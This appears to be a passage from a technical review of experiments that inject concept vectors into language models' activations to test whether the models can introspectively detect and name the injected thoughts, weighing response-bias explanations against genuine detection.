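Lederman and Mahowald also estimated the log-odds at intermediate layers by converting the activations into token probabilities. For plain questions that the models normally answered with No, injection mostly favoured No. For the question about the thought, it favoured Yes, even on trials where the final answer was No. Godet asked for this kind of continuous comparison, and in these larger models it supports a real difference between the questions. However, the controls still did not have matched starting values.

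Their second set of controls kept the wording of the experiment but changed what the model had to detect. One version asked whether another model had received an injected thought, which the tested model could not know. At many layers, the tested model said Yes about as often as when asked about itself. At those layers, the reports probably come from a bias that this type of prompt brings out.

At other layers, the models reported their own injected thoughts more often, but Qwen still had a substantial bias. With a strong injection at layer 30, it claimed to feel that it had hands 29% of the time and said Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind 16.3% of the time. It detected injected thoughts more often than it made either claim, so this bias explains only part of the result.

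The distinction between the layers may partly reflect prompt length, because the question about another model came with a longer prompt. When Lederman and Mahowald wrote a similarly long prompt about the tested model itself, the rate of Yes also fell. They withdrew an earlier claim that the gap showed direct access to internal states. With a short prompt about another model, the rate of Yes rose considerably, though it often remained below the rate for the original question. Controls therefore need to match the test question in length and layout as well as in starting log-odds.

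### A correlation of 0.999

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, compared the shifts in log-odds directly in Llama 3.1 8B. They injected vectors at eight layers and five strengths, and asked the model either a question about an injected thought or a factual question whose correct answer was No. The log-odds for the question about the thought started at −3.96. With the strongest early injection, they rose by 3.19, and the log-odds for the factual questions rose by 3.22. Across all 40 settings, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average.

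The yes/no question therefore gives no evidence that this model detects the injection, since its answers to unrelated questions change similarly. The 97.3% accuracy the researchers first calculated for the strongest injection is also misleading because it adjusts for the model's initial preference for No. The average log-odds of Yes after the injection were still −0.77, so the model would usually have answered No.

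The results don't show a general push towards Yes either. At layers 8 to 30, injection lowered the log-odds of Yes on both questions by 0.1 to 0.4 on average, which moved the log-odds for the question about the thought further from zero. Hahami and colleagues don't give the starting log-odds for the factual questions. If those were much lower, equal shifts would also be evidence against a pull towards zero proportional to the distance from it, because the factual questions should have shifted more.

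In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (July 2026), Hahami, Sinha and Jain used the same correlation to support two incompatible conclusions. They conclude in the main text that the yes/no test is confounded in small models, but in an appendix that the Yes answers reflect "genuine sensitivity" to the injection. The appendix describes different layers and strengths but gives the same correlation and the same average of −0.006 ± 0.033. The main text reports this average as the difference between the two shifts, whereas the appendix reports it as the shift of the control alone.

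The correlation doesn't distinguish between these readings because it doesn't depend on the overall size of the shifts. Shifts of 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly with shifts of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. In the earlier paper, the control moved by as much as 3.22, which supports the main text and contradicts the appendix.

The paper's broader claim that small models can introspect rests on two other tests. In one, the researchers inject a vector into one of several numbered sentences, and the model has to say which number. In the other, it has to say which of two sentences received the stronger injection. The researchers move the injection between positions, so neither a push towards Yes nor a preference for one number can raise the score.

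Llama 3.1 8B picked the right sentence out of ten 88% of the time in a good early-layer setting of the 2025 paper. In the July paper, its average over all layers and strengths was 16.8%, compared with 10% for guessing. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also found above-chance performance in three open models, even with shuffled position labels. The models can use some trace of the injection in their answers, but only under certain conditions.

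Training on the first test raised the average score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 9.6% to 60.6%. The researchers report that this improvement carried over to comparing strengths, where the average rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. But guessing would score 50% on that task, so the trained model was hardly better than chance on average, although it reached 100% in its best setting.

### Something unusual, or an injected thought?

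A model may find the altered sentence only because it stands out. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, all 32 attention heads in the layer just after the injection gave that sentence the largest increase in attention weight. A model could also pick out a sentence in capital letters without using any information about its internal state.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this possibility by adding trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought anyway. When the researchers added an option for manipulated text, the models still failed to reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart.

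These results suggest that the models may be detecting that something is unusual without distinguishing its source. This criticism differs from Godet's, because a model that detects an unusual state has more than a general tendency to say Yes, even if it misidentifies the cause.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3 27B detects injected thoughts. They found components, which they call gates, that favour the answer No and are most active when there is no injection. Injection reduces their activity. When the researchers restored the gates to their normal activity, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the reduced activity into the model without an injection, it reported an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time.

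A single direction for Yes can't explain their results. For 23.3% of the tested pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported a thought both when the researchers added the difference between the two vectors and when they subtracted it. If a single direction controlled Yes, one of these changes should have made Yes less likely. Godet's explanation is still consistent with this result, because disturbances in opposite directions could both weaken a default No.

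The effect of post-training also leaves both explanations open. The base version of Gemma reported a thought on 42.3% of trials without an injection and about as often with one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, injection lowered the rate of reports by 11.5 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning. After direct preference optimization, which reduced false reports almost to zero, injection raised the rate by 9.8 points. Training may have created the ability to detect injections, or it may have given the model a default No that a disturbance can weaken.

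A pull towards an even split is a weaker explanation of the results for some concepts. Gemma detected the vector for "trees" 97% of the time and gave no false reports when nothing was injected. The most useful next test would check whether the same gates support No on unrelated questions with matched starting log-odds, and whether injecting "trees" changes those answers too.

### Why the name of the concept matters

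A bias towards Yes can't explain why a model names bread instead of oceans. Correct names are separate evidence, and Lindsey's 20% success rate includes them. But the vector for bread also makes the word "bread" more likely. If the disturbance from the vector causes a false Yes, the model has to name something, and the vector can supply the word while the model writes its reply.

Lederman and Mahowald found signs of this in Qwen. When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, the detection rate changed little, but at later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". Correct guesses also tended to appear later in the reply than wrong ones, which suggests that the vector needed time to override the default guess.

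*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) compares how often a model names an injected concept when asked about its thoughts with how often it does so under a comparison prompt that doesn't mention thoughts. When asked about its thoughts, Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of concept injections and 9% of random ones, but named the right concept on only 3.3% of trials. Under the comparison prompt, it named the concept on 8.7%. Among the models that followed the comparison prompt, only Gemma 3 27B named concepts more often when asked about its thoughts.

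Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoided most of this problem by removing the vector before asking the question and having the model answer with a number from a shuffled list of nine concepts. A tendency to write "programming" doesn't help the model choose the number beside that word unless the model connects the two. In the best of 24 prompt conditions, the model identified programming 99.9% of the time and death 89% of the time, but never cats or bread. The researchers read these choices from a layer near the end of the network, not from the final output.

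The choices carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which concept the researchers had injected. Neither a bias towards Yes nor random noise could produce this result. Lederman and Mahowald object that the result shows only that a trace of the concept persists, not that the model recognises the concept as an injected thought. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. Naming was most accurate under a prompt where yes/no detection was no better than chance, so a model can name an injected concept without reliably detecting the injection.

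### Where the dispute stands

Godet's objection is correct for the yes/no test in Llama 3.1 8B and probably in the other small models where the two curves moved together. In those models, a Yes is not evidence of introspection. The later location tests show that such a model can still carry usable information about an injection.

Lindsey's result is stronger evidence than a count of Yes answers, because the model had to name the concept and gave no false reports. But control questions that the model already answers with a very firm No can't rule out the objection, and the naming is weaker evidence because the vector was active while the model named the concept. The experiments on small models don't show that Opus 4.1 has the same problem. Settling that would require Opus 4.1's log-odds on matched controls.

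The results from larger open models make it unlikely that a simple shift toward "yes" or "no" explains every report. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have the best evidence that information about a particular concept remains after the injection ends, and Lederman and Mahowald show how much the yes/no result depends on the layer and prompt. Neither study establishes that a model represents its own state as altered.

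A better version of the test would remove the vector before the question and use at least 50 matched controls, half with baseline answers that favor No and half with baseline answers that favor Yes equally strongly. It would also include trials that alter only the text. If the answer to the question about the thought shifted much more than the answers to the matched controls, and the model could tell altered text from altered activations, neither response bias nor a general sensitivity to unusual input would be enough to explain its answers.
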